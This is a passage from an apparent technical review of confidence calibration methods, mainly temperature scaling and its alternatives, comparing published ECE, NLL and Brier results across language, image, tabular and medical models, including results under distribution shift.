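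On this view, most readers will never get the calibration reported after target-fitted scaling, because they don't have the labels to fit the temperature. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, an open language model from Meta, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.062 when they fitted a temperature to each subject's labels. A user without those labels who runs the model unscaled gets 0.260.

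Supporters of the baseline can answer that a reference can be informative even if it isn't available to users. A target-fitted temperature shows how much of the error a better choice of temperature could remove, and therefore how much a method loses by doing without labels. Researchers who report an ECE on a target task already have the labels needed to fit that temperature. When the new method also uses target labels, as vector scaling does, the objection doesn't apply, because both methods use the same information.

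The objection does hold when someone uses the temperature-scaled result to reject a label-free method for failing to beat a temperature fitted on target labels. It also holds when someone dismisses a training method because ordinary training plus temperature scaling does equally well, but the network's eventual users will have no labels to fit a temperature.

### What four references measure

The meaning of "compared with temperature scaling" depends on where the temperature came from. Shen and colleagues are unusual in reporting results for all the main sources, along with their own method, Thermometer, which predicts a temperature from unlabelled questions. The table gives their averages over the 57 subjects.

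| Temperature | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None (unadjusted model) | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| Source-fitted, on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer, no target labels | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Target-fitted, on all the subject's labels | 0.062 | 1.205 |

Thermometer had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on fewer than about thirty labels from the target task, but a higher ECE than one fitted on more.

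How good Thermometer looks depends on the reference. Its ECE is 70% lower than the unadjusted model's, 34% lower than with a temperature fitted on source data, and 26% higher than with a temperature fitted on all the target labels.

Beating the unadjusted model shows that the correction is better than nothing. The unadjusted model is a relevant baseline only for people who would otherwise leave the model alone. It is a weak baseline if the model is overconfident, since almost any temperature moderately above 1 would beat it.

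A *source-fitted temperature* is the more appropriate comparison for a label-free method, because it also needs no target labels. In this test, it achieved 71% of the ECE reduction and 91% of the NLL reduction of a temperature fitted on all the target labels. Source-fitted temperatures transfer better to some targets than to others.

Anyone who can label some examples could fit a temperature on a few target labels instead of using a label-free method. Comparing the two shows how much labelling the label-free method avoids. In this test, Thermometer avoided labelling about thirty questions per subject, which matters much more if each label takes a specialist an hour than if it takes a minute.

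With *many target labels*, temperature scaling competes with other methods that use the same labels, and it sets an approximate limit on how well methods that choose one temperature without them can do. The limit is exact if researchers fit the temperature by NLL on the test examples themselves, because no other single temperature can have a lower NLL there. A label-free method's NLL is then the NLL at the best temperature plus an extra amount from choosing a different one. If the target-fitted temperature in the table is the best one, Thermometer's NLL of 1.220 is the minimum of 1.205 plus 0.015 from choosing a temperature without target labels. For the source-fitted temperature, the extra amount is 0.048.

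ECE has no such limit, because the temperature with the lowest NLL need not have the lowest ECE. Tao and colleagues make this point about their own "oracle", a temperature fitted to human answers on the test set. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE was 3.48%, while fitting to one random answer per calibration example gave 2.82%. *PseudoCal* calls its own oracle an upper bound for all other methods, which is too strong for the same reason. A method that does more than set one temperature can also beat the oracle on NLL.

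MMLU averages only about 250 test questions per subject, so part of the 0.062 is the upward bias of ECE in small samples, which no method could remove.

### How papers use the references

Luo and colleagues fit a temperature without labels by comparing a chat model's confidence with that of the same model before instruction tuning. They use labelled temperature scaling as a "supervised reference baseline" and also call it an oracle or a lower bound on the error. But on MMLU, their own method had a lower ECE than labelled temperature scaling for three of the four models in the main comparison, including Gemma-3-12B-Instruct (8.6% versus 9.7%).

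The small calibration sets probably explain much of this. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on MMLU's validation questions, which number only about 27 per subject. That is close to the number of labels, around thirty, at which Thermometer and temperature scaling performed about equally well. The labelled temperature in this table therefore shows what temperature scaling achieves with few labels, and a reader who takes it for an upper limit will wrongly conclude that the label-free method has almost nothing left to gain.

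The experiment on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, used 30% of the examples for calibration, so the reference is much closer to an upper bound on performance. The label-free method still had a lower ECE for two of the five models, but the labelled temperature had a lower Brier score for both. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the label-free method had an ECE of 2.8% and a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 5.2% and 0.213 for the labelled temperature. Judging by ECE alone, a reader would conclude that labels had made the probabilities worse.

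*SupportCal* builds on the method of Luo and colleagues. Its main comparison includes that method, the unadjusted model and three prompting-based methods, but not labelled temperature scaling. Compared with Luo and colleagues' method, SupportCal lowered average ECE from 6.7% to 5.1% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 7.8% to 5.7% on MathQA. These are clear improvements, but a reader can't tell whether 5.1% is close to the lowest ECE possible with a single temperature.

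The gap matters most where the remaining error is large. For Yi-1.5-34B on MedMCQA, SupportCal left an ECE of 10.3%. If a target-fitted temperature also left about 10%, the model would need a more flexible correction. If it left 3%, the label-free method would have chosen the wrong temperature, and better use of unlabelled data could help. One of the prompting methods reached 4.6% on this model, but it averages answers over different option orders, so its result doesn't show what a temperature alone could do. Since SupportCal's calibration examples came from labelled benchmarks, one extra fit per model would have shown which case applied.

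| Paper | Unadjusted | Source-fitted | Few target labels | Many target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on MMLU | Yes, on MedMCQA and MathQA |
| *SupportCal* | Yes | No | No | No |

Luo and colleagues and *SupportCal* both propose methods that require running at least one additional language model over the calibration questions. Neither paper reports results for a temperature fitted on another task, the strongest alternative that needs no target labels. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement over the unadjusted model would have come from reusing such a temperature.

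## Whether more flexible methods do better with the same labels

A correction with many parameters can remove kinds of miscalibration that a single temperature cannot, but it needs more labels to fit. To find out which effect matters more, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared 19 corrections for two-class models and 19 for models with more classes. Their benchmark, *CalArena*, contains stored predictions for 1,791 pairs of a trained model and a dataset. For each pair, they fitted every method on the same labelled validation examples and scored it on the same test examples.

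Most of the pairs are tabular. The older tabular models include logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The newer ones are neural networks, eight of them foundation models pretrained for tabular data. The image models range from LeNet to recent vision transformers, and there are no language models. The corrections include the scaling and binning methods described earlier, splines (smooth fitted curves), and gradient-boosted trees such as CatBoost, which learn a general function from the old probabilities to the new ones.

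The main score is how much a method reduces the Brier score. No correction of a model's outputs can lower its refinement error, so any reduction must come from better calibration. A correction that discards information about the classes raises the refinement error, which makes the reduction smaller. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to negative log-likelihood (NLL) because a single confident mistake can make the NLL infinite.

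### Where temperature scaling ranks

The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score for each part of the benchmark. The methods compared include the unadjusted model.

| Task and models | Datasets | Pairs | Temperature scaling | Rank | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, older tabular | 104 | 832 | 0.0024 | 11 of 20 | 0.0036 (quadratic scaling) |
| Two classes, newer tabular | 30 | 314 | 0.0014 | 11 of 20 | 0.0025 (quadratic scaling) |
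| Two classes, images | 3 | 13 | 0.0281 | 12 of 20 | 0.0348 (Venn-Abers) |
| More classes, older tabular | 65 | 520 | 0.0041 | 11 of 20 | 0.0065 (CatBoost) |
| More classes, newer tabular | 8 | 84 | −0.0002 | 10 of 20 | 0.0003 (splines) |
| More classes, images | 6 | 20 | 0.0409 | 8 of 20 | 0.0517 (structured matrix scaling) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1 | 8 | 0.0032 | 3 of 10 | 0.0042 (ensemble temperature scaling) |

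Temperature scaling ranks in the middle everywhere except on ImageNet. In six of the seven rows, it achieved between 56% and 81% of the best method's gain. In the remaining row, newer tabular models with more than two classes, no method helped much. Gains were also small for tabular models in general, where even the best correction lowered the Brier score by less than 0.007. On the 20 image pairs with more than two classes, the gap between temperature scaling and the best method was larger than that, at 0.011.

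The best method changes from row to row. CatBoost came first on the older tabular models with more than two classes but 13th on the newer ones. Venn-Abers, a variant of isotonic regression, came first on two-class images but did worse than doing nothing on newer tabular models with more classes. Structured matrix scaling, a penalised form of matrix scaling, was the most consistent method for more than two classes. It came first once and second twice in the three parts where the researchers could run it.

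That result warrants some caution because the four inventors of structured matrix scaling also built the benchmark. They had already tested the method on the older tabular predictions and on some of the same image networks. On the newer tabular models, which are a fresher test, the method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0002.

### Whether the measure changes the winner

The next table compares methods on the 20 image pairs with more than two classes. It shows how much each method lowered the Brier score, the NLL and the expected calibration error (ECE), and how it changed accuracy.

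| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.577 | 8.87 | +0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.492 | 8.52 | +0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.537 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.001 | 0.210 | 3.06 | −1.33 |
| Unpenalised matrix scaling | −0.101 | −7.63 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

Structured matrix scaling performed best on every measure, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the measure. Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling on the Brier score and worse on NLL and ECE. Temperature scaling achieved 97% of structured matrix scaling's reduction in ECE, 93% of its reduction in NLL and 79% of its reduction in the Brier score. ECE covers only the predicted class, so it doesn't measure improvements in the probabilities of the other classes.

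Recalibration can raise accuracy even though it can't reduce refinement error. If a network gives "cat" slightly too much probability on every image, it will classify some dogs as cats, and correcting the bias switches those predictions. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it missed an accuracy gain of a little under one percentage point on these image networks.

On ImageNet, the best method depended on the measure. Ensemble temperature scaling came first on the Brier score and ECE but third on NLL, behind both a penalised version of vector scaling and ordinary temperature scaling.

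Histogram binning can score well on ECE and badly on other metrics, because it matches probabilities to observed frequencies group by group, which is close to what ECE measures. On older two-class tabular models, a version with ten groups of equal size had the best ECE and the worst Brier score of the 20 methods compared. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered ECE by 2.8 points but also lowered accuracy by 74 points. For this reason, Berta and colleagues report ECE only as a diagnostic and do not rank methods by it.

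### The number of classes and labels

Many corrections exist only for two classes. The usual extension, one-versus-rest, corrects each class's probability separately, as a "this class or not" question, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This works well with three classes, where one-versus-rest splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on the older tabular datasets. When the comparison also included datasets with four, five and six classes, structured matrix scaling did better overall.

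With 1,000 classes, every one-versus-rest method except Platt scaling made the ImageNet models worse. Platt scaling's gain was 0.0011, about a third of temperature scaling's. Full matrices were too slow to fit. Only two methods had a larger Brier gain than temperature scaling, and one of them, penalised vector scaling, was ahead by 0.0001.

Ordinary vector scaling did not improve results on ImageNet, and it did much worse when the researchers fitted it on raw logits instead of log-probabilities. Softmax ignores a constant shared by all of an image's logits, and the constant still cancels when they are all divided by a single temperature. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a different number, which turns the constant into a different shift for each class.

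*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* breaks down its results on 65 tabular datasets by the number of labels, which CalArena does not do. Structured matrix scaling had the best average rank in every group, whereas the performance of unpenalised methods varied widely with the number of labels and classes.

### Why the best correction may not be linear

A single temperature can fail even on normally distributed logits if their variance differs between the classes, as noted earlier. Suppose a two-class model outputs a single logit, and a higher logit means that class A is more likely. Among inputs of class A, the logits are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Among inputs of class B, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the correct log-odds of A at a logit of $z$:

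$$\log 2 - \frac{(z-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(z+1)^2}{8} = 0.32 + 1.25z - 0.375z^2$$

| Logit | Model's probability of A | Correct probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.5% |
| −1 | 27% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 67% |

The model is underconfident at a logit of −2 and overconfident at 3, so any temperature that improves calibration at one end worsens it at the other. The correct probability also rises and then falls as the logit increases, a shape that neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can produce. It falls because B's logits are more spread out. A logit of 3 is two standard deviations from both means, which makes A only twice as likely as B.

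*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* derives the squared term for logistic regression on normally distributed data and extends the result to $K$ classes. In general, each new logit depends on products of pairs of old logits, and the correction has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, about a million for 100 classes. If every class has the same spread, the products cancel and matrix scaling is enough.

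For two classes, quadratic scaling adds only a constant and a squared term to temperature scaling. On the older tabular models in the benchmark, temperature scaling reduced the Brier score by 0.0024, compared with 0.0030 when the constant was added and 0.0036 with both terms. On the newer tabular models, the constant increased the reduction from 0.0014 to 0.0025, and the squared term added nothing. On the image models, the squared term made the reduction slightly smaller, at 0.0321 compared with 0.0339. The theory is right that a temperature alone is too simple, but adding a constant was enough on two of these three sets of models.

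### How penalties keep a large matrix from overfitting

With more than two classes, the inventors of structured matrix scaling left out the squared terms because there would be too many to fit. Their method first fits an ordinary temperature. It then gives class $k$ the new logit

$$(1 + v_k)\,z_k + \sum_{j \neq k} M_{kj}\, z_j + b_k$$

where $z$ are the temperature-scaled logits, $v_k$ adjusts the class's own multiplier, $M_{kj}$ lets the logit of class $j$ influence class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. If all these numbers are zero, the result is temperature scaling. The fit minimises NLL plus a penalty on each of the three groups of numbers:

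$$\lambda\,\frac{g^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}} \times \text{size of the numbers in the group}$$

Here $g$ is the number of values in the group, $n$ is the number of calibration examples, and the user can set $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\tau$. Suppose both exponents are 1 and $\lambda$ is the same for all groups. With 100 classes, the penalty on the 9,900 cross-class numbers is then 99 times as heavy as the penalty on the 100 multipliers, and ten times as many labels make every penalty ten times lighter. With few labels, the correction therefore stays close to temperature scaling, and it moves away only as far as the data support. Fitting the temperature first puts the logits of all models on a similar scale, so the same penalties suit both overconfident and underconfident networks.

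In Guo and colleagues' comparison, unpenalised matrix scaling raised the ECE of a ResNet on CIFAR-100. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* shows the same failure in NLL and how completely the penalties prevent it. The table gives reductions in NLL, so a negative number means the correction made the network worse.

| Dataset and network | Temperature scaling | Structured matrix scaling | Unpenalised matrix scaling |
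|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.134 | 0.273 | −8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.608 | −35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.961 | 0.970 | −29.0 |

On CIFAR-10 the matrix has only 110 parameters and does little damage even without penalties. A single temperature achieved between 94% and 99% of the gain from structured matrix scaling on the eight deeper networks in the test, but less than half on the two LeNets, which are small and inaccurate.

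The relative difference is bigger on tabular data. Over 1,365 experiments, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0024 on average and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.0046. When the methods were ranked by NLL across the 65 datasets, only structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. The ranks of temperature scaling and no correction were too close to distinguish.

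In the same experiments, the original temperature scaling program by Guo and colleagues often failed to converge on the best temperature and made the Brier score worse, raising it by 0.0112 on average. They fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Although this program and a sound one both fit a single temperature, the gap between them was about six times the gap between sound temperature scaling and structured matrix scaling.

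### Ensemble temperature scaling

Users who need every prediction to stay the same can't use matrix scaling, but they can still do more than fit one temperature. Ensemble temperature scaling, which Zhang, Kailkhura and Han introduced in 2020, averages three sets of probabilities:

$$w_1\,p(T) + w_2\,p(1) + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The weighted average combines three sets of class probabilities: the temperature-scaled ones, the model's own, and a set that gives every class an equal share. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The average keeps the model's ranking of the classes unless the first two weights are both zero, because none of the three sets reverses the order of any two classes. The equal share caps confidence, as Laplace smoothing does. If it has a weight of 0.05 and there are 1,000 classes, the limit is about 95%. This helps if a network is occasionally wrong even on its most confident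 predictions.

In CalArena, the method did about as well as temperature scaling on the smaller multiclass tasks and clearly better on ImageNet, where it improved the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling. Its NLL on ImageNet was worse, however, and the fitting program may have missed the minimum. Temperature scaling is the special case in which the first weight is 1, so a fit that minimised NLL should have done at least as well on the calibration images. Three free parameters are unlikely to overfit enough to explain the difference on the test images.

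### A separate temperature for each input

Tomani and colleagues used a small neural network to compute a separate temperature for each input. The network has two hidden layers of five units and fewer than 100 parameters, and it takes the ten highest logits, sorted from highest to lowest. Sorting removes the information about which class each logit belongs to, so the temperature depends only on the pattern of values, such as whether the highest logit is far above the rest. Accuracy stays the same because all of an input's logits are still divided by a single positive temperature.

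They tested nine image networks and reported these ECEs in percent:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 12.96 | 3.64 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.39 | 2.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 2.98 | 5.91 | 2.94 | 1.43 |

The average ECE was 30% lower than with ensemble temperature scaling. The paper also reports calibration gain, a measure based on a proper score that covers all the classes, and by that measure the advantage nearly disappears. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, ECE was more than four times as high with a single temperature as with a temperature per input, but the single temperature achieved 92% of the calibration gain (1.92 versus 2.09).

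Fitting the extra parameters also requires labels. With 2,500 or more ImageNet calibration images, a single temperature had about twice the ECE of the per-input method. With 1,250 images, a single temperature had an ECE 29% lower than the per-input method, and ensemble temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all, 60% lower than the per-input method.

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, set each input's temperature using the features that the classifier computes just before its logits, which hold more information than the logits. They trained a variational autoencoder to arrange these features in one cluster per class. A small network then turns an input's likelihood under each cluster into a temperature. Inputs near the centre of a cluster tend to be easy to classify and get a low temperature, and inputs far from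 every centre get a high one. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet's ECE fell from 5.8% to 3.8% with a single temperature and to 3.0% with this method.

The method also improved the ranking of inputs by confidence, which matters when a human reviews doubtful cases. Joy and colleagues scored the ranking by how accuracy rises as the least confident predictions are removed. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the score was 79.8 without correction, 79.6 with one temperature and 81.3 with a temperature per input.

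However, in at least one of the comparisons, they chose the baseline's single temperature by ECE on the validation set instead of the usual NLL, and ECE is noisy. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the single temperature raised the ECE from 0.9% to 1.9%. Some accuracies also differ slightly between the corrections. A positive temperature can't change accuracy, so the compared figures may come from different training runs.

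CalArena includes neither of these methods, and it leaves out some related ones because they were too slow to run. Its rankings therefore can't show whether the gains of 2021 and 2022 hold for newer models. Tao and colleagues got poor results with input-dependent temperatures, but they fitted them to majority labels on inputs where people disagree, so those results don't answer the question either. The boosted trees in CalArena are a looser comparison because they can also treat each input differently. Without penalties designed for calibration, they were less reliable than simpler methods.

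### A method that changes training

Other methods avoid the limits of post-hoc correction by changing the model itself. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose CALM, which fine-tunes a language model while adjusting a separate multiplier and constant for each token's logit. The training is bilevel, with one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner problem trains the model to give the right answers under the current multipliers and constants. The outer problem changes the multipliers and constants to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which lowers confidence. The inner problem limits this effect, because raising entropy alone would push the model towards giving every answer the same probability.

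They tested four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, many of them about science and medicine. In the main comparison, they trained CALM and fitted the temperature on a different dataset of general instructions. In a second comparison, they used labelled questions of the same kind as the test for both methods. The table shows ECE in percent.

| Model | Unadjusted | CALM, other data | Temperature, other data | CALM, matching data | Temperature, matching data |
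|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 17.8 | 10.5 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 8.2 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 5.6 |

When the temperature is fitted on other data, CALM has a lower ECE than temperature scaling for three of the four models, sometimes by a wide margin, but its ECE is higher for all four when the temperature is fitted on matching data. For Llama, fitting on the general instructions gave a temperature of 0.53, which raised the confidence of an already overconfident model, while fitting on matching questions gave 2.18. CALM's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a temperature that is wrong because it was fitted without target labels.

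CALM remains useful to people without such labels, but its results are less reliable than they look in the table. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, Mistral's average ECE was 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. They also chose the learning rates from twelve combinations by lowest ECE, and measuring ECE requires labelled questions. If those questions came from the target task, a temperature fitted on them would have been the fairer comparison. Training CALM takes about two hours on a data-centre GPU, while fitting a temperature takes less than a minute.

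The comparison also depends on the calibration measure. Class-wise ECE checks the probabilities of all four answer options, not only the chosen one. With matching data, CALM had a lower class-wise ECE than temperature scaling for Vicuna (5.4% compared with 5.6%) and OLMo 2 (7.7% compared with 8.8%). If a model favours option A whatever the question, CALM's constants can correct this but a temperature can't.

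CALM also raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points when trained on matching data. Applying temperature scaling to the CALM-trained model could keep that gain and lower the ECE, but Jin and colleagues did not test this combination. Temperature scaling might help a simpler method even more. Fine-tuning Llama with a fixed penalty on confidence raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 74.2%, compared with 68.1% for CALM, but left an ECE of 21.3%. If most of that error is plain overconfidence, a single temperature fitted on the same labelled questions would remove it without reducing accuracy.

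## Whether a temperature fitted on other data carries over

Many people who need calibrated confidence have labelled examples only from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a public benchmark. They can fit a temperature on those examples and use it on the target task. This made the Llama model that Jin and colleagues tested much more overconfident, but in other tests it removed more than half of the calibration error.

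### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of seven methods, including an uncorrected network, temperature scaling, dropout and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They trained image networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and fitted the temperature on clean validation images. They then tested on copies of the test images damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths.

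They also used 37 million records from Criteo, an advertising company, to predict whether a user would click on an ad. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had an ECE above the upper quartile.

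| Data | Position | Uncorrected | Source-fitted temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
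| Criteo | Lower quartile | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On both image datasets in this study, a temperature fitted on clean images was better than none at every quartile. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the median ECE by 61%. People still usually cite the study as evidence that temperature scaling fails under distribution shift.

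Temperature scaling removed a smaller share of the error as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 61% at the lower quartile to 38% at the upper one, and on ImageNet it fell from 46% to 21%. The remaining error was also large. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.180 at the upper quartile, eight times the error at the lower one.

The ensemble stayed better calibrated on badly damaged images and needs no calibration labels, but it takes ten times as much compute to train and run, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Neither method improved calibration on the Criteo data. The ensemble's ECE was slightly higher than the single network's, and temperature scaling did worst of the three.

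### Why the same correction can help or harm

The invented two-class model from earlier always has a logit gap of 3, and so a confidence of 95.3%. It is right on 80% of the source data, so the temperature fitted to that data is 2.16, which lowers its confidence to 80%. Suppose its logit gap is still 3 on the target task but its accuracy differs.

| Target accuracy | Error without correction (points) | Error at a temperature of 2.16 (points) | Best temperature |
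|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 1.37 |
| 80% | 15.3 | 0 | 2.16 |
| 70% | 25.3 | 10.0 | 3.54 |
| 60% | 35.3 | 20.0 | 7.40 |

The temperature always lowers the model's confidence by 15.3 points, from 95.3% to 80%. This removes the whole calibration error if the target accuracy is 80%, but only 43% of it if the target accuracy is 60%. The correction helps whenever the target accuracy is below about 88%, halfway between the old and new confidence, so it does harm only if the target task is much easier than the source.

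Suppose the model is right on 98% of the source data. The best temperature for that data is 0.77, which raises the model's confidence to 98%. If its accuracy on the target data is 80%, using this temperature there increases the calibration error from 15.3 points to 18.

Distribution shift usually lowers a network's accuracy by more than its confidence, so the network becomes overconfident. A temperature above 1 fitted on the source data then reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it. A temperature near 1 changes almost nothing, and one below 1 makes the overconfidence worse.

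The Criteo results fit the last case. The median negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.788 without correction and 0.829 with the source-fitted temperature. At an infinite temperature, every prediction is 50% and the NLL is 0.693. Because the loss is convex in the inverse temperature, no temperature above 1 can give an NLL higher than 0.788. The fitted temperature was therefore almost certainly below 1. This is plausible because Ovadia and colleagues trained the network for a single pass through a very large dataset, which gave it little opportunity to memorise examples and become overconfident.

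### Chest X-rays from another hospital system

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature below 1 fitted on one hospital dataset carries over to another. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They fitted one temperature for each network and condition on CheXpert's 202 frontal validation images, then applied it unchanged to about 1,700 to 1,800 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital system.

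| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE before and after | Brier score before and after | Confidence on wrong answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.049, 0.050 | 83.3%, 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.182, 0.187 | 72.1%, 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.057, 0.057 | 79.1%, 81.9% |
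| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.159, 0.162 | 70.2%, 74.1% |

ECE rose in two cases, fell in one and stayed the same in one, and all the changes were within the margin of error. Confidence on wrong answers rose in all four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ECE alone can hide a change that matters for safety, since a doctor is more likely to follow a wrong answer given with high confidence.

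The rise follows from the temperatures. Dividing a logit by 0.746 multiplies it by 1.34, which moves every probability further from 50%. A confidence of 70% becomes 76%, and 90% becomes 95%, whether the answer is right or wrong. The predictions don't change, so the same answers are wrong, but with higher confidence. This would also happen on CheXpert, where the temperatures were right, so higher confidence on errors doesn't show that a temperature has failed to carry over. Lower confidence on errors doesn't show good calibration either, because a very high temperature would bring every confidence close to 50%.

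The ECE and Brier scores are better evidence on that question, and show no clear benefit from the source-fitted temperatures. For ResNet-50 on pleural effusion, the ECE stayed at 0.181 although all the logits grew by a third, so the model's main error was probably not one of scale. If the condition was more or less common at the second hospital, for example, correcting the error would require adding a constant to the logits, and even a temperature fitted on MIMIC-CXR labels would have left much of the error.

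The temperatures are also uncertain. A set of 202 images is small, especially for a rare condition such as pneumothorax, and Zhang and colleagues had already used the same images to choose which version of each network to keep.

### Satellite images under cloud

A model that is already well calibrated on source data has a temperature near 1, which gives no protection when the data shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each, for four satellite-image datasets. They fitted each temperature once, on 400 clean images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur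 at five strengths.

On clean images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the general-purpose ones. At the third of the five cloud strengths, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the encoders became severely overconfident. Applying the fitted temperatures made almost no difference, as ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose ones.

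These results suggest a limit to the favourable 2019 findings. The source-fitted temperature helped on corrupted CIFAR-10 images because the networks were already overconfident on clean ones. Many newer image models are well calibrated on clean data, so a temperature fitted on that data makes little correction there or on other data.

Lehmann and colleagues deliberately kept cloudy images out of the calibration set, because someone deploying a model would often have no labelled ones. They conclude that temperature scaling can't counteract the damage, but they tested only a temperature fitted on clean images. Fitting a temperature on cloudy images would have shown how much of the 0.400 came from the wrong temperature and how much from errors that no single temperature can remove.

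Some of the harm would remain whatever temperature was used. A common safeguard is to send the least confident predictions to a person. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank to almost nothing as the corruption grew. Confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and a single temperature can do little to fix that.

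The alternatives also had drawbacks. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at the third cloud strength, but they made ECE worse at the fifth for one encoder, Prithvi. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its own fit, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Natural shifts and a deliberately higher temperature

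Simulated damage may not resemble the shifts models meet in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with natural shifts, including new scanners for mammograms, different staining of tissue samples, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data), and compared ten post-hoc corrections.

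The most consistent correction for single models was temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added a number of these photographs, which are unrelated to the task, equal to about 10% of the number of labelled source examples. They gave each photograph a label with equal probability for every class, then fitted the temperature on the combined set in the usual way.

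The loss on the texture photographs is lower when the model is less confident, so including them raises the fitted temperature. In the invented example with 98% accuracy, suppose there are 100 source images and ten texture photographs, all with a logit gap of 3. Each texture counts as half right, so the apparent accuracy falls to 103 out of 110, or 93.6%, and the fitted temperature rises from 0.77 to 1.12.

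| Temperature fitted on | Confidence | Error on source data, 98% accuracy (points) | Error on target data, 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 98.0% | 0 | 18.0 |
| Source images and textures | 93.6% | 4.4 | 13.6 |

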